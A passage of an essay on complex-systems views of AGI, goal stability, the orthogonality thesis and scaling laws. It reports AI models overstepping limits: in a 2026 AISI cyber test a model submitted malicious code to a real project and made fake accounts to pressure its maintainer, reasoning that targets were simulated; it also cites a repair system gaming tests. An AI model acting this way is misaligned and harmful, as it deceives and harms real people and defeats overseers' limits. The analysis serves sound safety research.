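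Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy. They say nobody can model even how a parrot masters a new situation, at any level of exactness. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it still assumes that builders must model the parrot. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can partially emulate complex systems, as a weather forecast does with the weather. To prove AGI impossible, they would have to show that no partial emulation could be good enough for it.

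Their best attempt to show this is an argument about data. A system that learns from examples needs examples that represent the cases it will meet. Smith argues that nobody can collect such examples of conversation, because the relations between successive remarks follow no regular distribution. Landgrebe and Smith add that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy.

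The number of possibilities matters less than the complex-systems school suggests. There are more pairs of 20-digit numbers than stars in the observable universe, but a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply any pair. A learner that finds rules or patterns doesn't need to see every case. Changes in the patterns are a more serious problem, since a system trained on old conversations might fail when people start talking about new things in new ways. Finding out how badly it fails requires testing.

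Loosemore would reject the modelling requirement too, because he believed that builders could find a mind by experiment without deriving its behaviour. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could engineer or emulate a process like evolution because nobody can model it, but here they assume the same modelling requirement they are defending.

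### Predictions about language

Landgrebe and Smith made testable predictions. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning had worked for translation but could not be extended to dialogue. In the 2022 book, they called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They expected conversational machines to fail by, for instance, missing puns or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

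OpenAI released ChatGPT within months of the book's publication. Large language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, and leading ones reliably pass for people in short, controlled versions of Turing's test. In 2023, the Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought these models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning, and took them as strong evidence against the book.

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and the chapter "Why machines will not master human language". Landgrebe and Smith now apply the argument to language models, which they describe as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They say a language model uses patterns from its training data to compute a likely continuation of the text it receives. They regard ChatGPT as narrow AI, despite its very wide range, because it can respond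 only about subjects its training material covers.

In his 2024 paper, Smith lists "language production and interpretation", alongside chess and Go, among the tasks where narrow AI has already shown the capacity people were looking for. This concession is hard to reconcile with the 2019 prediction. If mastery of language is sufficient for AGI, Smith must mean much more by "mastery" than producing and interpreting language. "Full generality" is similarly flexible, since a critic can always find a conversation that a machine handles badly, and people handle some conversations badly too.

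### Results from 2026

Smith's paper also lists tasks at which he believes narrow AI "will forever be" unable to achieve any success, including reading medical scans to diagnose disease, managing a company, settling a dispute, and anything creative. He adds that AI models built to advance research will fail because science depends on tacit skills, such as sensing that two streams of data don't quite match.

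The claim about scans has already failed. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent. The AI supported doctors rather than replacing them, but this is clearly a success of some kind.

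Mathematics provides a harder test. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place. The invariant subspace problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Mathematicians had worked on this for decades. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that constructs a transformation with no such part, so the answer is no. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

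Like Claude, an unreleased OpenAI model has solved mathematics problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted the model's manuscripts, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI*.

In their 2026 defence, Landgrebe and Smith argue that recent audits of benchmark methods seriously undermine the case based on test scores. This is a reasonable worry about many benchmarks, since the questions may have been in a model's training data. It doesn't apply to an open problem, because nobody had an answer that the data could have included. The proofs therefore count strongly against the view that these systems can't deal with anything new. They also show that builders can make a machine that produces original mathematical research without having a predictive model of a mathematician's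 brain.

Landgrebe and Smith could also reply, as they have argued, that people deserve the credit for what machine learning produces, just as people deserve the credit for Cologne Cathedral. That may be fair, but it doesn't support the claim that machines will never equal human performance. Their own definition of AGI includes any AI that copes with problems in the world around people about as well as people do, whoever deserves the credit.

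The results don't show that machines can do everything people can. Smith points to practical know-how, using examples from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2024 offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would be unable to do by the end of 2025. Marcus's list included keeping children safe in an unfamiliar home and learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails. A proof about infinite-dimensional spaces is no evidence that a machine can or can't do these tasks. But even if no machine could ride a bike yet, it wouldn't follow that nobody could ever build one that can.

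The results also don't settle questions about consciousness, because a person can accept every proof Claude produces and still share Landgrebe and Smith's view of machine consciousness. They follow the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer has mental features only because observers attribute them to it. If all observers disappeared, a dollar bill would still be a piece of paper, but it would no longer be money. Landgrebe and Smith say that consciousness in a machine would depend on observers in the same way, whereas people are conscious whether or not anyone is watching.

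The meaning of "intelligence" is also in dispute. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, answer yes. A common definition of general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. The philosopher Feser (2026) objects that people who start from this definition haven't seriously asked what intelligence is or how anyone could establish that a machine has it. If Feser is right, good performance doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent. But the impossibility argument then becomes a claim about what to call such machines, much more than about what they will be able to do.

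The Astral Codex Ten reviewer concludes instead that complexity may make AI impossible to align with people's goals, rather than impossible to build. People often build things they don't understand, so they might be able to build an intelligent system without ever being able to formally guarantee its safety. The book's argument for claim B would then support the weak version of claim C, and would undermine the reassurance in the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

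### Can a machine have purposes of its own?

Another argument that AGI is impossible starts from what living things do. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that a body isn't enough to give a robot goals of its own. The robot would also have to maintain its own existence, as an organism does.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). Organisms are autopoietic (self-producing), as Goertzel thought beliefs are. A cell, for example, makes the proteins and membranes that keep it going. Jaeger thinks this gives every organism a first goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. A bacterium pursues that goal when it swims towards food. A program gets its instructions, data and objectives from people, so he thinks it always acts on someone else's behalf.

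Jaeger concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely within the present, purely algorithmic approach, and that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory. This conclusion follows partly from his definition of general intelligence, which requires the ability to set one's own goals. He grants that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks.

Jaeger's argument therefore concerns agency more than competence. A chess program can beat its programmers even though they gave it its goal. Similarly, when a language model proves a theorem on request, the proof is no less valid because someone else chose the problem. Jaeger may be right that nothing matters to such a system for its own sake. He would need a separate argument to show that this limits how well it can reason, plan or carry out the goals people give it.

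## Would a self-organising intelligence keep the goals it was given?

Thórisson planned to hold AERA to its goals by preventing it from rewriting the part of itself that manages them. Goertzel and Weinbaum doubted that goals could stay fixed for long in a mind that was really developing.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's widely used definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition applies only to an agent that is separate from its surroundings and already has a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas ask how agents and goals come to exist. They argue that setting a goal means picking out a problem, and that a fully general intelligence would have to find its own problems as well as solve them.

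They also argued that a designer could not get round this with a "universal goal" that covers everything, because anything the agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another. An agent has to favour some outcomes over others before it can act intelligently.

### Goals as products

Weinbaum and Veitas take the term "individuation", meaning the process by which a distinct thing comes to exist, from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. One of their examples is two people who need to act together but disagree about what to do. As they argue, either might change her mind, or they might find that they disagree more deeply than they thought. Any point they settle gives them some shared understanding that will shape their later dealings, but their remaining differences may upset it. Weinbaum and Veitas say nobody can deduce the result in advance, because the two people settle it only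 by arguing. They think of organisms, minds and societies in the same way, as stable for a while but never finished.

In a mind, individuation takes the form of "sense-making", or coming to distinguish objects and the relations between them. A baby who hears speech for the first time can't ask what the words mean, because she doesn't yet know that there are words. Weinbaum and Veitas think that every mind starts in a similar state, and that even the distinction between itself and the world comes later. They therefore disagree with "enactive" theorists, who, much like Jaeger, hold that a living system's first value is to preserve itself. A self has to exist before anything can value preserving it, and Weinbaum and Veitas think the process that forms the self doesn't aim at self-preservation.

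They describe this process as a network that changes in roughly six steps:

1. The network begins as a varied population of simple agents, which can affect one another.
2. By chance, some agents affect one another more than they affect the rest, which creates a faint boundary around them.
3. Agents whose states already match to some extent interact more often, much as connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. The boundary becomes sharper.
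4. Some interactions start to recur and to depend on one another in a loop, like Goertzel's groups of magicians. The group now maintains itself and has an identity.
5. The loop gradually gains and loses parts. Each version shares most of its parts with the one before, but after many changes the group may be radically different.
6. Groups like this act as the agents of a higher level, where the process repeats. Each level limits what can happen on the levels next to it.

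Weinbaum and Veitas propose to measure how closely a group's members are connected by its "integration", *I*. This is the total uncertainty about the members' separate states, minus the uncertainty about the state of the whole group:

*I*(*P*) = Σ *H*(*p*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*)

Here *P* is the group, *p*ᵢ is each member, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. Two lamps that switch on and off at random each have one bit of uncertainty. If they are independent, the pair has two bits, so the integration is 2 − 2 = 0. If they always match, anyone who sees one lamp knows the state of the other, so the pair has one bit and the integration is 2 − 1 = 1. A group stands out if its integration is much larger than the information it shares with the rest of the network.

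Weinbaum and Veitas suggest that intelligence depends on both how integrated a group is and its "operational complexity", or how many different things it can do. They add the second measure because a group can be highly integrated without doing anything interesting, like a thousand lamps that all flash together. They don't specify how to combine the two measures, and their formula for operational complexity seems to contradict their description of it. They write that completely independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but the formula adds up the information that parts of the group share, which is zero for independent agents. They acknowledge that the theory still needs better measures.

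Weinbaum and Veitas think an agent's values form in the same way as everything else in the network. The values begin as loose and often conflicting "proto-values", much as buyers and sellers of the same goods at first settle on quite different prices in different places. As information spreads, the prices converge, although nobody chose the final price in advance. Once some proto-values become stable, the agent starts to regulate them, as a body regulates its temperature, and they become part of what it is. Goals are therefore a late product of intelligence, and step 5 allows them to keep changing.

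None of this shows that an artificial mind's goals will change much. Weinbaum and Veitas had no working simulation and left building one for future work. Their theory also allows for identities that have almost "crystallized", so it is consistent with an AI whose goals hardly ever change. And they concede that open-ended intelligence seems "inherently unpredictable as to its final products", which makes it hard to use for anything and gives someone who wants a useful machine a good reason not to build one this way.

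In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a system with a fixed purpose eventually reaches a ceiling, and that an open-ended system must construct new purposes when it exhausts the old ones. They propose building in a directive to construct new purposes, so their design still begins with something its designers chose.

### Goals as scaffolding

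Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015) applied the idea of open-ended intelligence to AI safety. It reviewed a 2014 book of the same name by Bostrom, who argued that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Goertzel thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated every intelligent system as a reward maximiser, and so worried about what a powerful one would do with a foolish goal. He wrote that this describes people poorly, because their goals shift constantly and have only limited influence on what they do.

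OpenCog has explicit goals, and Goertzel called it far more goal-driven than any human. But he expected those goals only to guide it, because other processes also run in the system and can change the goals. What the programmers specify may only help the system's self-organising intelligence get started. He called explicit goals "useful scaffolding", which AGIs would probably leave behind as they modified themselves.

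His main analogy is a growing child, who gets better at achieving what she already wanted and also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. An AGI that kept maximising its original goals no matter what would not develop in this sense. If people try to close off an intelligence's routes of development, Goertzel wrote, "it is going to open them up anyway".

He listed the core claims of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's camp, and tended to accept that an AGI that could modify itself freely would probably stop pursuing the human-friendly goals it started with. He mostly rejected the claim that this would lead to human extinction.

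Goertzel also argued that AGIs that hold on to their goals would lose out to those that don't. Suppose one AGI may create any successor it likes, while its rival creates only successors that share its goals. Goertzel expected the first to win a struggle for power, because it has more designs to choose from. But this is a big advantage only if the most capable designs tend to come with particular goals. If a successor of any ability could have almost any goal, the rival could build an equally capable one that shared its own, and its only disadvantage would be the effort of checking the successor's goals. So the argument depends on intelligence and goals being hard to separate, which Bostrom denies.

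The child analogy is stronger, but it shows only that values can change in a mind that nobody designed to keep them. Goertzel bases his claim that every attempt to limit development will fail mostly on the history of evolution, in which nobody was trying to keep anything fixed.

### Which pairings are possible, and which are likely?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For instance, a superhuman AI's only final goal could be to make paperclips.

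In his 2015 review, Goertzel objected that "level of intelligence" isn't well defined, and that some kinds of mind may suit some goals much better than others. He objected more strongly to the words "in principle". The laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, he wrote, but nobody worries much about it. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice.

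Muehlhauser and Goertzel had already discussed an AI that aims to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel admitted that such an AI could be intelligent under his own working definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. But he felt that the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals.

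Muehlhauser was right that an AI that wanted only images of Mickey Mouse would have no reason to care that Goertzel found the goal stupid. In 2015, Goertzel argued instead that a complex system is very unlikely to organise itself into something superhumanly intelligent with such a goal. He also rejected the argument that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. People will build and teach AGIs, so AGIs won't be random minds.

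Weinbaum went further in a comment that Goertzel quotes, calling the orthogonality thesis "deeply flawed" because competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". He may be right about how minds usually develop, but that wouldn't make other combinations of competence and goals impossible.

In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel conceded that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system. He and Bostrom can therefore both be right, because any goal may be possible for a superhuman AI even if stupid goals are unlikely to arise through self-organisation. They disagree about which minds people will produce when they build and train AI, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't answer that. But if the thesis is true, nobody can assume that an AI will acquire good goals just by becoming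 more intelligent.

Goertzel is also right about random minds, but that is only limited reassurance. GenProg's repairs weren't random either, since they had to pass its developers' tests, but it passed by emptying the lists it was meant to sort. A dangerous goal also doesn't have to be as strange as making paperclips. If training rewards a system for finishing tasks, a tendency to finish them with little regard for anything else is a fairly natural result. Goertzel complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no rational basis for estimating the odds of disaster, but he had no better basis for his own view that the odds are low.

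### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argued against the best-known stories about AIs with badly chosen goals. In one, from Gary Marcus, people program an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore called this AI the "Maverick Nanny". He thought the story contradicted itself, because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but also believes that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. If a person proposed to make everyone happy this way, most people would take it as a sign of insanity.

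Loosemore suggested that designers could add "checking code" that makes the AI consult its programmers whenever its plans might not match their intentions. Yudkowsky thought checking was a good idea, but objected that an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might find that the most effective way to do so is to rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI wouldn't check with the programmers before rewiring them. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that the AI would put efficiency above everything else, and a designer could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

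Loosemore thought such stories seem plausible only because people imagine one type of AI, which stores its knowledge as logical statements, scores each possible state of the world and seeks the highest score. It also follows what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that it never considers that the reasoning behind its conclusions might be wrong. But an AI as intelligent as its makers would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken and its searches often stop early. It would therefore have good reason to doubt any reasoning that concluded it should drug the whole human race.

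As an alternative, Loosemore proposed "swarm relaxation", in which a large number of simple units adjust their states to satisfy many weak constraints at once. People seem to read bad handwriting in a similar way. The shapes of the letters, the neighbouring words and the topic all suggest what a word might be, and the reader settles on the interpretation that fits most of these clues, so one misleading stroke rarely matters. Loosemore wanted an AI's motives to work like this too. A plan to drug everyone would conflict with what people say they want, what the programmers are telling the AI, and thousands of other things it knows about happiness. He later told critics that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently at the same time for such a plan to go ahead.

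His argument depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose an AI has 11 checks on a plan, and each wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad plans. If the errors are independent, a majority of the checks will approve only about one bad plan in 3,400, but if all 11 have the same flaw, they will all approve the same one in ten. Constraints that an AI learns in the same training could easily share a flaw.

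Loosemore admitted that nobody had built a complete swarm relaxation AGI, but he counted about seven billion people as natural examples. Nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type at all. People are good evidence that swarm relaxation minds can work, but weaker evidence that such minds are safe. Most people wouldn't drug the whole human race, but some have done terrible things for what they thought was the general good.

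The essay is also hard to reconcile with Loosemore's earlier argument on SL4 that nobody could derive a mind's overall behaviour from its mechanisms. In the essay, he predicts from the mechanism that the mind will be stable. He can still point to people as examples, but then his prediction depends on how closely an AI's constraints resemble people's.

### Understanding without caring

The standard reply to Loosemore is that an AI can understand what its makers meant without caring about it. People know that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it leads to children, but those who use contraception don't feel they are making a mistake. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of smiles it detects might know that its programmers wanted happiness. It would use that fact to predict what they will do, but nothing in its design would make it change its goal. Yudkowsky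 thinks people who expect otherwise imagine a "ghost in the machine" that reads the code and decides whether to obey it.

Loosemore answers that this still assumes a separate goal that the rest of the mind can't influence. The constraints that let a swarm relaxation system understand happiness would also affect what it does. He adds that the stories are supposed to be about engineers who did their best and failed anyway, so it is unfair to object that the engineers might leave out an obvious safeguard.

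Each side is right about the design it has in mind. Loosemore's argument has some force if an AI uses the same machinery to understand people and to choose its actions, but very little if the AI keeps the two apart. A related danger is that an AI might behave well only while it is weak. In 2015, Goertzel suggested that researchers could learn about this danger from experiments on AIs below human level. Much more capable systems are available for such experiments now than were available then.

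Language models are closer to the design Loosemore proposed than to his logical type, though they don't match it exactly. They are large networks in which many small influences combine, and they don't calculate an explicit score for each state of the world. They also understand what people mean. If someone asks a leading model whether drugging everyone would be a good way to follow an instruction to make people happy, it will say no and explain why. So Loosemore was right that a highly capable AI need not interpret its instructions in a crudely literal way. But a model that rejects a plan when asked about it may still carry out that plan when working on a task.

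### A model that attacked after calling the attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

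The test put unusual pressure on the model because AISI had set up the task incorrectly, so it had no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, the testers also hadn't told models to avoid manipulating people. They hadn't thought models with alignment training would need to be told.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's record of its work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another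 program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence that a real person would suffer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked less often, but still did so in three of 25 runs.

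Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that the researchers tested in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

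Although this looks like an AI that knows but doesn't care, Mythos 5 may not have been using the knowledge it showed when questioned, because it often reasoned while working that its target was simulated. Its reasons were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think a drive to complete assigned tasks probably caused it, though they had no details of the model's training to confirm this.

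The pattern is a problem for Loosemore, who expected many weak constraints to correct one another's errors. Here the errors were all in the same direction, and the model's relevant knowledge made little difference to its behaviour. Loosemore could fairly reply that language models aren't true swarm relaxation systems, but then his proposal would have no evidence from any machine.

The incident doesn't support Goertzel's scaffolding argument either, because Mythos 5 hadn't outgrown the goal it was given. It pursued the task too hard and ignored limits that its testers had taken for granted.

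### Do intelligence and good values go together?

In his 2025 essay, Goertzel argues that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal in practice. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be more compassionate. Humans are more intelligent still, and he thinks this lets them empathise with a wider range of creatures. He adds that training can influence language models' behaviour, which suggests that machines can learn values.

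The comparison between animals has a weakness. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so they would have reasons to evolve compassion whether or not they were intelligent. Octopuses are also highly intelligent, but most live alone and some eat other octopuses. Humans have used their intelligence to set up factory farms as well as charities.

The evidence from training may even count against Goertzel's claim that intelligence and values are deeply intertwined. If people can change a model's values without changing how intelligent it is, its values come from its training and not from its intelligence. That is good news for people who want to train AIs well, but it fits the orthogonality thesis better than it fits Goertzel's claim.

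Järviniemi and colleagues compared models more directly by running eight of them through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recording how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, each more capable than the last. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did so in 8 per cent of runs, and the more capable Mythos 5 in 60 per cent. When the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.5 did not try this, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill at overcoming them.

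The rates were much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 0 per cent for Opus 5.5. These models may have better values, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figures therefore can't show that more intelligent models have worse values, but they don't support the idea that values improve automatically with intelligence either.

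## Did deep learning prove the school right?

The models in those cybersecurity tests were built with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of units. Goertzel and Thórisson doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI, and Loosemore had recommended a quite different approach. Yet it has produced capable systems that nobody designed in detail or fully understands, which is roughly what the complex-systems school said builders would have to accept.

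### What engineers choose and what training finds

The engineers who build a large language model choose its architecture, which is the arrangement of its units and connections, and the data it learns from. They also choose an objective, which scores how well the model is doing, and an optimiser, a procedure that changes the model to improve that score.

Engineers don't choose a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) describes the traditional arrangement, in which each unit multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the results and one more adjustable number, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. A large language model has billions of weights. They typically start out random, and an optimiser changes them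 step by step.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and should turn 2 into 6. Its output is 2*w*, and the objective is to minimise the squared error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error shows that a larger *w* would reduce it, so the optimiser raises *w*, perhaps to 1.8, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* very close to 3. A person could work out the 3 directly, but nobody can do that for billions of interacting weights.

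A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or error, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares training to adjusting a set of knobs, like those that control a shower's temperature, to get better predictions.

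Someone can know all the engineers' choices and still not know what a particular weight does. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* contrasts language models with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. People wrote Deep Blue by hand, so they can see what any piece of its code contributes. In a language model, the machinery behind a single behaviour might occur in a thousand places. Training also involves chance, so, as Wolfram notes, repeating it produces a different network each time.

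Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call such systems "grown, not crafted", and a review of their book in Lawfare lists this among the main dangers they see. They are right that nobody wrote the weights, but an emergentist can agree and use the word "grown" with approval.

The word can mislead, though, and Trott has reservations about using it uncritically. Engineers can read every weight in a network, return it to an earlier point in training, and make a thousand exact copies of it, while a gardener can't do the equivalent with a plant. Training also isn't self-organisation in the strict sense, which requires that no plan come from outside, because the engineers' objective guides every change to the weights.

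### Which predictions came true?

Members of the school and their critics made several claims about how people would or wouldn't get capable AI.

| Prediction | Who made it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Builders will succeed by experiment, without a theory of intelligence | Loosemore | Right |
| Standard methods will stall | Loosemore, Thórisson | Wrong so far |
| General ability needs a special self-organising architecture | Goertzel, Thórisson | Wrong for the abilities machines now have |
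| Nobody can forecast a complex mind's overall performance | A strong reading of Loosemore | Wrong on average, partly right for single tasks |
| Running neural networks on huge computers is wishful thinking | Yudkowsky | Wrong |

Loosemore deserves credit for the first of these. AI companies made their progress through enormous numbers of experiments, and they still have no theory that would have told them which weights to use. But he recommended experimenting on hundreds of different designs that stayed close to human psychology. The companies instead mostly enlarged and refined one architecture, the transformer, which draws little on psychology, and used an optimiser to find the mechanisms.

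This also avoids Wilson's objection that hundreds of designs would cover very few of the possibilities. The slope of the error shows which way to move each weight, so an optimiser doesn't have to find a good set by luck. Loosemore had asked how anyone could get from the behaviour they wanted to the rules that would produce it. Training often does this without anyone deriving the rules.

Loosemore's prediction that researchers who ignored complexity would never join their pieces together has held up badly. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. He could reply that deep learning succeeded because its engineers stopped trying to design the mechanisms, and so hadn't ignored complexity. This defence has some merit, but if every success counts as accepting complexity, the prediction can't fail. Thórisson can't use it, because he classed neural networks with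 the hand-built methods that he thought would never lead to general intelligence.

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel still wrote that scaled-up language models "are not going to give us AGI", because they lack the cognitive architecture it needs. He expected some combination of technologies to produce AGI by about 2029, or possibly a little sooner. That forecast is still open, especially as people disagree about what counts as AGI. But Hyperon's architecture was supposed to make broad reasoning possible, and broad reasoning has appeared first in systems without it. Goertzel could point out that companies now surround their models with tools, stored notes and other software, and that this is a sort of architecture. However, engineers write much of it by hand, so it is weak evidence that a mind has to organise itself.

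Yudkowsky did no better by the same standard. In his 2008 essay, he recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks, and his answer was "emphatically not". He listed five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a computer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. The others were to wait for the internet to become intelligent, to program in a vast number of common-sense facts, to copy a brain, and to simulate evolution. He granted only that the last two would eventually work.

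Yudkowsky never called the neural network route impossible, but he treated it as wishful thinking. Of the routes on his list, it most resembles what happened. He argued that people who want to fly need a concept of lift, not just the knowledge that birds somehow manage it. In 1783, however, the Montgolfier brothers sent people up in a balloon after a lot of trial and error, even though they wrongly believed that smoke made it rise. Yudkowsky's worry about safety has held up better, because deep learning succeeded without giving anyone a way to prove that a network will behave well.

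The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky that week, wrongly called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what people already know, and language models do this by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Much of the order inside them therefore comes from the text, not just from the interactions of simple units.

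### How loss falls with compute

If nobody can derive a network's behaviour from its parts, one might expect each bigger network to be a leap in the dark. For average performance, it isn't. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues described a language model's loss, *L*, as a power of the compute, *C*, meaning the number of calculations that go into training it:

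*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.054

Here *C*₀ is a constant. With the exponent rounded to 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. The loss therefore falls at a regular rate, but halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues didn't expect the law to hold for ever. Far beyond the sizes they had studied, their equation for compute contradicted their equation for data, so they expected their predictions to break down before that point. A loss can't keep falling towards zero anyway, because some text is unpredictable. However good a model is, it can't be sure what comes after "My favourite colour is". Later formulas therefore include a floor, *c*, and apply the power law only to the loss above it:

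*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

In this version *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. Leaving out the floor distorts the estimate of *b*. Suppose a model's loss is 2, of which 1 is the floor, and *b* is −0.05. Ten times the compute reduces the rest from 1 to 0.89, so the total falls to 1.89, a drop of about 5 per cent. Someone who forgot the floor would calculate an exponent of about −0.024, less than half the size of the true one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that researchers can easily make errors of this size in practice.

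OpenAI used the formula with a floor to forecast the loss of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its engineers fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using any results from it. GPT-4's final loss on code that wasn't in the training data was very close to the forecast.

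OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a single problem, a bigger model can do worse than a smaller one.

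OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. In the "hindsight neglect" task, for example, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Can people forecast abilities now?

By 2026, researchers had better forecasting methods, but still none that was dependable for every task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a curve directly from the training budget to a model's scores and finds that scores on several popular benchmarks are predictable. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Performance jumps on some tasks, declines on others, and on others gets worse before it improves.

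The same paper points to a regularity that holds despite much of this. Models with the same perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token, tend to have the same capabilities, even if nobody knew beforehand what those would be. But after the main training run, companies train their models a lot more to follow instructions or solve problems, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute can differ widely as a result.

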